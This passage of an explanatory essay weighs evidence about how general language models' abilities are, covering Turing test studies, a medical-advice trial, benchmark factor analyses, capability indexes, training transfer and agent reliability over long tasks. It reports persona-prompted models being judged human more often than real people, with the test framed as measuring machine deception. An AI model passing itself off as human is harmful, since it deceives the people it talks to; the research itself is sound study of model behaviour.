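Language models can sometimes pass as human without a prepared list of tricks. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public online test in which each judge talked to one partner, either a person or a program. With the best prompt they tried, GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7 percent of games, compared with 22 percent for ELIZA and only 66 percent for real people.

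Their 2025 experiment was closer to Turing's original design. Each judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges would therefore pick a program that nobody could tell from a person about 50 percent of the time.

| Program | Instructions | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play a particular character | 73% |
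| Llama 3.1 | Play a particular character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | Seem human | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Seem human | 36% |
| ELIZA | Its usual rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Seem human | 21% |

According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, this was the first study in Turing's format to find that judges took models for human as often as they did actual people. When GPT-4.5 played a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang, judges identified it, rather than the real person, as the human nearly three times out of four.

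The two GPT-4.5 results came from the same model. Changing its instructions doubled its score without changing its knowledge of law or chemistry. Unlike the therapist and the marooned girl, which hid how little a program knew, the introvert mostly hid GPT-4.5's knowledge. Human or Not's blog post *How Persona Prompting Helps AI Pass the Turing Test* explains that models often give themselves away with answers that are too accurate or comprehensive. The scores don't rank these systems by competence, since GPT-4o, which can write working software, scored about the same as ELIZA, which can't add two numbers.

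Passing is still good evidence of a broad ability to hold a casual conversation. ELIZA had the same five minutes and the same kind of judges, but it scored 50 points lower than GPT-4.5 did in character. Nobody restricted the topic, so GPT-4.5 had to respond sensibly to whatever came up, which none of the 1991 programs could do.

Passing the Turing test is much weaker evidence of anything else, because the test probes only what the judges ask about. Most judges in 2025 made small talk, which doesn't show whether a machine can do algebra, for example. Judges in the 2023 study based their decisions mainly on linguistic style and on social and emotional traits, which Jones and Bergen took as support for the view that intelligence in the narrow sense isn't enough to pass. They think the test is still worth running, largely as a measure of how well a machine can deceive people.

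Longer tests might be harder to pass. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues for longer conversations and describes ten experiments in which judges correctly identified ChatGPT-4 nine times. Judges who were guessing would get at least nine right about 1 percent of the time. But ten experiments is a small sample, and ChatGPT-4 is older than GPT-4.5. Human or Not reports that GPT-5 kept a significant success rate even in 15-minute conversations, but the post doesn't give the figure.

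*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) found no significant effect of length in a different setting. Participants tried to tell human group discussions from ones written by a model, and were right 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But they could only read the discussions, and extra time is probably more useful to a judge who uses it to ask difficult questions.

### Medical advice

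Fooling a judge is an odd goal for a chatbot, because most people want one to help them with something. A better test of its usefulness is whether people do better with it than without it.

Bean, Payne and colleagues published the results of such a test in February 2026, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a student at the cinema suddenly gets a terrible headache. The doctors agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

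The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Everyone chose a course of action and named the conditions they thought relevant. Each group gave 600 answers.

| | Models alone | People using the models | Control group |
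|---|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | About 47% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | About the same as chatbot users |

The 47 percent is an estimate from the published odds ratio. The people with chatbots did significantly worse than the people without them at naming conditions, but the two groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do.

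The correct answer got lost at two points. When given the whole scenario, a model named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. In conversation with a participant, it did so in only 66 to 73 percent of cases, partly because people left out information, as they did at the start of 16 of 30 sampled conversations. Participants then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of them were correct. Of the conditions that participants wrote down at the end, 39 percent were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

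The drop from 95 percent to about a third may exaggerate the problem. An answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed five would have had more chances to be right. The course of action is a fairer comparison because it allowed only one choice. On that measure, the gap between models alone and people using them was about 13 points, and it wasn't statistically significant for Llama 3.

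Users sometimes left out relevant facts, but getting those facts from a patient is part of a doctor's job. Two participants told GPT-4o about symptoms of the same dangerous kind of bleeding around the brain. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that person to get emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. A good doctor would have asked the second person how the headache started.

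Exams don't test this skill, because each question already contains the facts a candidate needs. Bean and colleagues gave the models medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored over 80 percent, while the people using it scored under 20 percent on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the human participants with a model that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results hardly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult.

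The trial was limited because its participants were only pretending to be ill, and they might have questioned a chatbot more carefully about their own symptoms. The models also date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether their users would benefit.

A small study of more recent chatbots suggests that one of the two problems remains. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to the kinds of questions patients ask. The physicians found clear differences in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, but the laypeople rated all three chatbots favourably and saw little difference between them. Ten people are too few to settle much, and the study didn't measure what anyone would have done with the advice. But if patients can't tell a better answer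 from a worse one, a better model won't necessarily help them choose.

Even experts don't always benefit from AI help. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and did worse in both cases than the AI alone. The models in the UK trial clearly had a lot of medical knowledge. This knowledge was evident when someone gave them a complete written case and accepted the answer unchanged, but ordinary users didn't reliably do either.

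### One model, many tasks

The range of tasks chatbots do is stronger evidence for transfer. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes how a language model learns statistical patterns in text to predict the next word. People use the resulting chatbots to write emails, come up with ideas and write software. The same model can also translate a contract or work out the interest on a loan. Nobody has to retrain it between requests, whereas DeepMind had to train MuZero again for every game.

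Training a model to predict the next word can produce many different skills because predicting well can require almost any of them. A model needs some French to continue "The French word for cheese is". Keeping track of what a computer program is doing helps it continue the program, and being able to do arithmetic helps it fill in the last line of a worked sum.

A model can even use tools by producing text. For example, developers tell the model that it can request a web search by writing a command in a certain format. An ordinary program detects that command, runs the search and adds the results to the conversation, and the model continues from there. Although conversation can seem like a narrow task, a chatbot becomes the core of an agent when developers add commands for editing files and running code, plus a loop that lets the model take one step after another.

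But prediction explains only part of what current models do, because companies also train them on examples of good answers, on mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check, and on using tools. Some of their success in these areas is therefore the kind of skill Chollet described, which developers produce through extra practice. The same unmodified model still does all these tasks, but its developers may have prepared it for many of them.

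### Transfer or coverage

The main objection is that nearly everything people ask a model to do may already have appeared in its training data, which includes much of the public web. The web contains translations, programs, solved equations and discussions of symptoms such as headaches. If training covered a task well, a model can succeed at it without much transfer.

Translation shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model learned a skill from examples or generalized from other material. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 40 gigabytes of web text after trying to remove pages that weren't in English. The model could still translate French into English, though badly. OpenAI then found about 10 megabytes of French in the data, one part in 4,000. Learning anything from so little is impressive, but the model hadn't learned French from English alone.

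In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for the same thing in the training data of PaLM, a much larger Google model. They found over 30 million pairs of texts that were translations of each other, in at least 44 languages. Nobody had put them there to teach translation. Smaller models trained without such pairs translated considerably worse than those trained with them, although the difference shrank as the models got bigger. The pairs explained much of the ability to translate, but apparently not all of it.

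New questions rule out simple recall, but a model may still have seen similar cases. Bean and colleagues wrote their scenarios from scratch so that the models couldn't have seen them, and concluded that correct answers required generalizing from other information. The first drafts, however, drew on published clinical summaries, and the conditions were common. A model had probably read hundreds of descriptions of a sudden headache with a stiff neck, even though the scenario about the student at the cinema was new to it.

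No training set could contain every combination of things that people ask chatbots for. Two hundred kinds of document on 10,000 subjects in 50 languages make 100 million combinations. A chatbot that can write a Welsh limerick about value-added tax is probably combining things it learned separately, not copying an existing limerick. This is a form of transfer, and far more than ELIZA could do. But limericks, Welsh and the tax rules were all in the training data, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks that require something missing from that data.

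In practice, users can't tell where a chatbot's coverage ends. A robotaxi won't accept a trip outside its service area, but a chatbot has no comparable map of what it covers, and companies mostly don't publish their training data. It may answer a question about a rare disease as fluently as one about the common cold. Asked to justify their choices, one participant in the medical trial said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

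## Whether scores on many tasks reveal one general ability

If users can't see where a chatbot's abilities end, researchers can give it many different tests and look at how the scores correlate. Psychologists have long done this with people. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common, and he proposed that a single "general intelligence" contributed to performance on all of them. AI researchers now use the same method on language models, with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) instead of mental tests.

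### The one-factor model

The simplest version treats every result as

score = loading × general factor + remainder.

The score is how far a model is above or below the average model on one benchmark, in standard deviations. The general factor is a single number for each model, on the same kind of scale. Each benchmark has a loading, which is how strongly its scores depend on the factor. The remainder covers everything else, such as luck or skill specific to that benchmark.

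Suppose the loadings are 0.9 for maths, 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for translation. A model that is one standard deviation above average on the general factor should then score 0.9 standard deviations above average in maths, 0.8 in coding and 0.7 in translation. If it actually scores 1.2 in maths, its remainder there is 0.3.

Nobody can observe the factor directly, so researchers infer the loadings from the correlations between benchmarks. If the remainders are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Here that gives 0.72 for maths and coding, 0.63 for maths and translation, and 0.56 for coding and translation. From these three correlations alone, researchers could recover the maths loading as √(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56) = 0.9. Squaring a loading gives the share of a benchmark's variation that the factor accounts for, which is 81 percent for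 maths, 64 percent for coding and 49 percent for translation, or about 65 percent on average.

Three benchmarks are too few to test the one-factor model well, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. Four benchmarks have six correlations but only four loadings, so the model can fail. If maths and coding correlated at 0.9, and so did translation and summarising, but every other pair correlated at only 0.2, no set of four loadings would fit and the data would need at least two factors.

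### What the analyses found

The first two studies of this kind are now dated, but later work builds on them. Kearns (2025) summarises both in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models released between June 2021 and January 2023. They found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks and described the results with three factors they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The fit was poor by the usual standards, as they expected with so few models.

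Ilić and Gignac (2024) found an average correlation of 0.73 between test scores across 591 models. They first tried to group the tests by categories from research on human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. A general factor plus one smaller factor did fit. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6 percent of the variation, almost the same as in the invented example.

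Kearns then analysed 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 percent of the variation the tasks shared. When he transformed the scores to stretch out differences near 0 and 100 percent, and added the models' size to the analysis, he got three factors, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 percent. He regards the disappearance of the dominant factor as an advantage of accounting for size. But the transformed scores gave almost the same three factors when he left size out, which suggests that the transformation made the dominant factor disappear.

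In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) applied a similar transformation to different data, and it made the first factor more dominant. Both analyses depend on reasonable statistical choices, so neither result is a direct count of a model's abilities.

Zhu's data came from a leaderboard that tests every company's models in the same way. On 6 July 2026, it had enough scores for 421 model configurations, counting one model at two effort settings as two. The main analysis used the 96 configurations that had results on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first of three factors accounted for 74.5 percent of the shared variation.

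Zhu asked whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and tasks done with tools, measure anything that academic benchmarks miss. If they don't, a company choosing a model for office work could ignore them. He set his hypotheses in advance and used two tests.

The structural test is whether the four economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. The analysis keeps a factor only if it is larger than those usually found in random numbers. Only one factor qualified, so the economic benchmarks failed this test.

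The predictive test hides one economic benchmark and predicts its scores from the other eleven. Predictions from the plain average of the eleven explained 77.1 percent of the variation in the hidden scores, while predictions from three factors explained 80.8 percent. The improvement was statistically reliable, which is evidence for more than one dimension.

The two tests give different results because a second ability can be too small to stand out from random factors in 96 results and still improve predictions slightly. Zhu concludes that anyone who claims a benchmark measures something distinct should say which test it passed.

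The predictive result gives only limited support for a separate economic ability, because the extra factors helped about as much with the eight other benchmarks, and the three remaining economic benchmarks stayed among the predictors each time. The advantage reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees, though these fitted the data less well. A single number captures most of the differences between models on this leaderboard but leaves out a little real structure.

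### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI found similar agreement in its own collection of results. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between models' rankings was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, so a model's ranking on one maths test predicts its ranking on another maths test only slightly better than it predicts its ranking on a test in a different subject. Epoch AI gives this agreement as the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on one scale of general capability.

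The index combines 41 benchmarks. Most models have taken only some of them, and old benchmarks become too easy, so a simple average wouldn't work. The ECI instead estimates a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark. The expected score follows the same kind of S-shaped curve as METR's time horizon, which one can write here as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))),

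where *s* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. With a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, a model at 140 should score about 12 percent, one at 150 should score 50 percent, and one at 160 about 88 percent.

Models that took several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old model took only an easy test, a new model took only a hard one, and a third model took both. The third model's two scores show how much harder the hard test is, so researchers can place the old and new models on the same scale.

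In Epoch AI's table from early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, compared with 126.2 for the original GPT-4. The top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, then surpassed Claude Fable 5 with a score of 167.

Small differences between these values mean little. The 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which includes the estimates for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 5. The units are also arbitrary, since Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Fable 5 scores 12.5 points above GPT-5, but it makes no sense to call it 8 percent more capable.

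The ECI is calculated by assuming a single dimension of ability, so it can't show whether there are others. Epoch AI's separate analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found one large dimension and a second barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on the second seemed good at agent tasks but bad at vision and perhaps at maths. Two models with the same ECI could differ in this way, so someone who needs a model to read diagrams would have to check its scores on vision benchmarks.

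### Why scores can rise together without transfer

A general factor describes differences between models, so it doesn't show that improving one model at maths would also make it better at translation. Suppose a company sells a bundle of three separate programs, one for maths, one for coding and one for translation, and doubles its spending on each of them every year. Scores on the three tasks will be almost perfectly correlated across the yearly versions, even though improving the maths program does nothing for the other two.

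Language models aren't bundles like this, but their scores also tend to rise on many tasks at once, because a newer model usually has more computing power behind it and more training data on many subjects. Four invented models show how strongly this can make scores on different tasks correlate. Two from 2023 score 20 and 30 percent in maths, and 30 and 20 percent in translation, respectively. Two from 2026 score 80 and 90 percent in maths, and 90 and 80 percent in translation. In each year the model that is better at maths is worse at translation, yet the correlation across all four models is about 0.95. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

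Researchers can partly correct for this. When Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's size predicts, the average correlation in his data fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu used release dates instead, because companies mostly keep the size of recent models secret. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor, and removing its effect lowered that factor's share from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though the margin of error includes no drop.

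Substantial correlations remain after both corrections, so neither size nor date fully explains them. But models of the same size and date can still differ in how much good training data they had on every subject. The corrections may also remove too much, because some of what improves with size or over time could be a general ability.

Even a correlation with no such cause wouldn't prove that there is a single ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this objection to Spearman. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills, and each benchmark draws equally on a random 60 of them. Two benchmarks will share about 36 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 36/60, or 0.6. All the benchmarks will be positively correlated and a one-factor model will fit quite well, even though the correlations come entirely from the overlap in skills.

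Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, looked for this kind of overlap inside individual models. They wrote sets of questions for ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning and recalling facts. For each ability, they found the roughly 1 percent of a model's parameters in certain layers that mattered most for those questions, set them to zero and reran ordinary benchmarks. They measured the drop in score as a share of the model's original advantage over guessing. If guessing scores 25 percent and the model scores 65 percent before the change and 45 percent after, the result is 20/40, or 0.5.

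Most benchmarks depended on several abilities. A well-known set of school maths problems depended most on recalling facts and understanding how things in a passage are related, and only moderately on the ability labelled quantitative reasoning. This mix of abilities looks more like Thomson's account than Spearman's. However, the study used three fairly small models, and some of the parameters it switched off may serve general functions that have little to do with the labelled ability.

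Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop the search for a hidden ability. They define generality as a model's expected performance over a range of tasks, which requires no assumption about what produces that performance. They also show that the models that score higher on Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles aren't always the ones people prefer to use.

This is sensible for a buyer who knows which tasks matter. It is less helpful for predicting success at other tasks, since the buyer would need a reason to expect success to carry over. Dhar and colleagues also propose measuring generality as the inverse of how widely a model's successes spread over levels of difficulty. By their formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 20 is less general than one that solves every task only up to difficulty 10, which can't be what they intend.

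### Training on one task and testing on others

A more direct way to look for transfer is to train a model on one kind of task and test it on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematics. They trained copies of one open model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same maths problems in different ways.

Some copies learned by imitation, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning. A larger model wrote solutions, the researchers kept those with correct answers, and these copies learned to reproduce them. Another copy learned by reinforcement learning. It wrote its own solutions and got a reward when the answer was right. The table gives average scores in percent before and after training, and its middle column shows the better of the imitation copies.

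| Tests | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, coding, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| The same without planning | 36.6 | 37.5 | 46.2 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The 51.0 is the average of the four scores that Huan and colleagues list, although their own table gives 60.0, apparently by mistake.

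Imitation and reinforcement learning both seem to improve reasoning outside maths, but much of that gain comes from one planning test, on which the original model scored only 10.7 percent. The model may often have failed to answer in the expected form, and training may simply have taught it to do so. Without the planning test, imitation brought almost no gain in reasoning outside maths, while reinforcement learning still added nearly 10 points. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage or following instructions, imitation made the model much worse.

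Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 20 models that other developers had trained. They compared the models using a "transferability index", which divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the gain in maths. The index can mislead when the gain in maths is small, because dividing by a small number gives a large result. One imitation copy, which had barely improved in maths, scored 741.5 for other reasoning tasks, while the reinforcement learning copy scored 79.6 despite having a higher average on those tasks.

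They think the difference arises because reinforcement learning changes a model less than imitation does. In reinforcement learning, the model practises on answers it could already have written, whereas imitation pushes it toward another model's way of writing. Their measurements fit this explanation, since the copy trained with reinforcement learning stayed closer to the original in both internal activity and word choice.

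The length of the solutions also matters. In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained one model on short worked solutions together with ordinary conversations. It scored 72.4 percent on school maths problems, compared with 40.7 percent for a version trained on conversations alone, but it did worse than that version on six of eight general reasoning tests.

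They also tested a larger model, LIMO, that had learned from only 817 maths problems with long solutions in which the writer checks and corrects the work. Relative to its earlier scores, it improved by about 10 percent on a graduate-level science test and about 12 percent on a logic test. The maths problems can't have taught it much science, but it also began to write much longer answers in other subjects, so it probably applied the habit of working at length and checking to them. This is real transfer because the habit is useful for many tasks, but it helps only if the model already has the relevant knowledge.

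Transfer can fail even between tasks that look very similar. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) studied seven models that developers had trained to do well on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a model fixes reported problems in real software. The seven scored between 13 and 33 points higher on it than the models they started from.

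Nearly half of the problems in the usual version of SWE-bench come from Django, a program for building websites. Shibaev and colleagues therefore used Django's code to create three new kinds of task, in which a model had to write a missing piece of the program from a description, finish a half-written piece, or find and repair a broken one. They added a fourth test of self-contained programming puzzles. If training for SWE-bench had taught the models to work on software in general, or even just on Django, they should have improved on at least the first three.

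In 18 of the 28 comparisons, the trained model did worse than the one it started from. One model gained 30 points on SWE-bench but lost 33 on repairing broken code, partly because it sometimes stopped following instructions. Shibaev and colleagues got a similar result when they themselves trained models on one of the Django tasks. All six models improved at that task but got worse in 13 of 18 comparisons on other tasks.

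However, six of the seven SWE-bench models improved at writing missing code from a description, but each by less than 5 points, about as much as chance could produce in a single model. DeepSWE-Preview, the only one of the seven that improved on most of the four tests, was trained with reinforcement learning. This fits what Huan and colleagues found, though a single model is weak evidence.

All these experiments used fairly small open models and narrow extra training. The largest companies train on many kinds of task together, so their models don't depend on maths training to get better at translation. Shibaev and colleagues accept that stronger models generally do better on most coding tasks, and that improvement across many benchmarks is better evidence of a general gain than improvement on one. This fits both the high correlations and the weak transfer. A large difference in general capability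 usually appears on almost any test, but a few extra points on one test may come from practice for that test.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness

A model that improves on every known benchmark may have been trained for all of them, so Chollet wanted tasks that are new to both the model and its developers. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is meant to provide such tasks through small game-like environments that come without instructions. A player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the environments.

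Scores rose quickly. The best model at the release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September. Astra scored 99.9 percent the same day with a different harness, the software that sends a model information, carries out its actions and controls how much of the earlier steps it can still see.

The 62.7 percent comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The 99.9 percent comes from a version with features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, meaning the text available to it at each step. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test. ARC Prize treats 62.7 percent as the figure to compare with other models, and says it isn't claiming that Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

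A comparison of Astra with Claude Opus 5 should use the standard harness, because otherwise the difference could come from the software around the models. But a model that loses track of what it has already tried may fail a game that it could have worked out. The standard score of 62.7 percent may therefore understate what Astra can do with a good record of its past moves. The higher score measures Astra and OpenAI's software together. Counting the software's help is fair if it also helps with ordinary work, but the score would be much less impressive if OpenAI had tuned the software for these games.

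Even 62.7 percent is a large change in six months, and it is hard to explain by a gain in general ability alone. Over the same period, the highest ECI value rose from about 159 to 167, which is close to its usual pace. ARC-AGI-3 may have a very steep curve, so that a modest gain in capability takes a model from near zero to a high score. Developers may also have prepared for it. ARC Prize keeps the scored environments from the public, but after March every developer knew what kind of game to expect. Astra's result is therefore good evidence that it can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but weaker evidence that it can solve other kinds of unfamiliar problems.

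A different test of learning gave a less favourable result. In July 2026, two months before Astra's release, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems get better at a hard task by attempting it. The first results suggest that they struggle to. People who can work out the rules of a new game usually also get better as they play, but a model that can work out the rules may not improve with practice.

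## From passing tests to working without supervision

A benchmark score shows how often an agent succeeds. Someone who wants to leave the agent alone also needs to know what happens when it fails, because a high level of automation removes the person who catches the errors. A programmer who reads every change can still get plenty of use from an agent that is wrong one time in ten. If the agent sends its changes straight to a live payments system, the mistakes reach customers before anyone finds them.

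Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds when it repeats the same or similar tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80 percent of their attempts at 100 tasks. The steady agent always solves the same 80, while the erratic one has an 80 percent chance of success on each attempt at any task. After some testing, the steady agent's owner knows which jobs to hand over. The erratic agent may fail tomorrow at something it got right today, so somebody has to keep checking all of its work.

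### How errors compound

A long job gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right with probability *p* and its errors are independent, its chance of completing *n* steps without an error is *p*^*n*. At 99 percent per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time if nobody corrects its errors.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
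| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

In a ten-step demonstration, agents with any of these error rates would usually look perfect. Over a thousand steps, an agent that gets 99 percent of steps right would almost never finish, while one that gets 99.99 percent right usually would. The calculation assumes that a single wrong step ruins the job, which isn't true of a typing error that the agent corrects a minute later.

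### A half-life for agents

Real tasks don't come with a count of their steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used time instead. He started from METR's time horizons, which measure tasks in skilled-human time, and supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that time. Its success rate would halve over each further stretch of a fixed length, as the amount of a radioactive substance does:

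*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50 percent horizon, which is also the agent's half-life. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has only one chance in four of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Setting *S* at 0.8 gives an 80 percent horizon of *h* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32*h*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80 percent horizon should have been about 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which is close enough given the noise.

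Claude Opus 4.5, a later Anthropic model, fits the half-life model much worse. Using its original set of tasks, METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success but only 27 minutes at 80 percent, where the half-life model predicts about 93 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore failed far more often on short tasks than the half-life model predicts for a model with such a long 50 percent horizon.

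Other models also differ from the prediction in the same direction, but by less. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) fits slopes to METR's original data. Those slopes imply that the 80 percent horizon is about 27 percent of the 50 percent horizon for OpenAI's o3 and 29 percent for GPT-5. Zhao's fits to METR's newer set of tasks include ten models with 50 percent horizons of at least 100 minutes. For nine of them, the 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 percent horizon.

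### Whether agents get safer as they go

By February 2026, Ord had dropped the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Hamilton (2026) had fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task, and the rate fell for every model. On that reading, an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton compares this to large, long-lived animals, which have so many cells that they would be expected to die young of cancer. They probably don't because their bodies are better at correcting errors.

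Hamilton's curve can be written as 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*κ*), where *κ* is 1 for a constant failure rate and below 1 for a falling one. Ord reports values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With *κ* at 0.6, the predicted 80 percent horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 is about 44 minutes, which is closer to 27 minutes but still too long. A *κ* nearer the human value would explain the gap, but Hamilton's estimate for the model was similar to those for other agents. Ord says he is puzzled and suspects that METR has too little data on any single model.

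Zhao objects that these curves can't show what happens within a task, because tasks also differ from each other. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant during each task, but its half-life is 10 hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Averaging over both kinds gives a 50 percent horizon of about 97 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 20, a ratio of 0.21 instead of 0.32. The agent's failure rate appears to fall as tasks get longer only because most of its successes on long tasks come from the kind it is good at. A mixture like this could also explain much of the odd result for Claude Opus 4.5.

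Repeating the same task helps to separate these possibilities. Two runs of a task will both succeed half the time if the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, but only a quarter of the time if it has an even chance on every task. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60 percent if the runs had been independent. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from particular tasks that the agent fails consistently.

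Using repeated runs, Zhao found no model whose failure rate clearly fell within a task. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, the results suggested that either the failure rate rises as errors accumulate, or a task's difficulty for the agent grows faster than its length. This depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as that the mix of difficulty is the same at every task length. The results on METR's newer tasks also varied with how METR had obtained the human completion times.

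The dispute matters to anyone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised. If the agent fails only at certain kinds of task, its owner can find out in advance which ones and keep those for people. If it fails at random, sorting the tasks won't help, and someone has to check every result.

The choice of curve also affects estimates of the 99 percent horizon, the length of task an agent can complete 99 percent of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the half-life model puts this horizon at about 4 minutes, while METR's curve, drawn through Opus 4.5's two published values, puts it at about 7 seconds. Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Ord concludes that 99 percent horizons are "deeply uncertain", although a lot of useful work needs that level of reliability.

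### The same task again

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability more directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, renamed data fields, made tools fail at random, and asked the agents how confident they were.

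Over two years, new models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on the assistant tasks. Most agents coped well when a tool broke, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Their stated confidence moved closer to their average success rate, but on the assistant tasks it got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. An agent working alone must be able to tell them apart to stop and ask for help at the right moment.

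One of their measures, outcome consistency, can fall when an agent improves. For an agent that succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, the measure is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that fails all five attempts scores 1, the same as one that succeeds on all five, while an agent that succeeds on four scores only 0.36. Some of the flat trend may therefore come from models that have started to solve hard tasks some of the time. That progress is useful to someone who checks the results, but it doesn't help much if nobody checks them.

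Rabanser and colleagues draw the same distinction. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. They also leave safety out of their overall score, because an average would hide the catastrophic actions of an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time. They tested agents on only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each.

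### The same question in other words

Users rarely phrase a request exactly as a benchmark does. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested more than twenty models on six benchmarks with several wordings of each question, after checking that the wordings meant the same thing.

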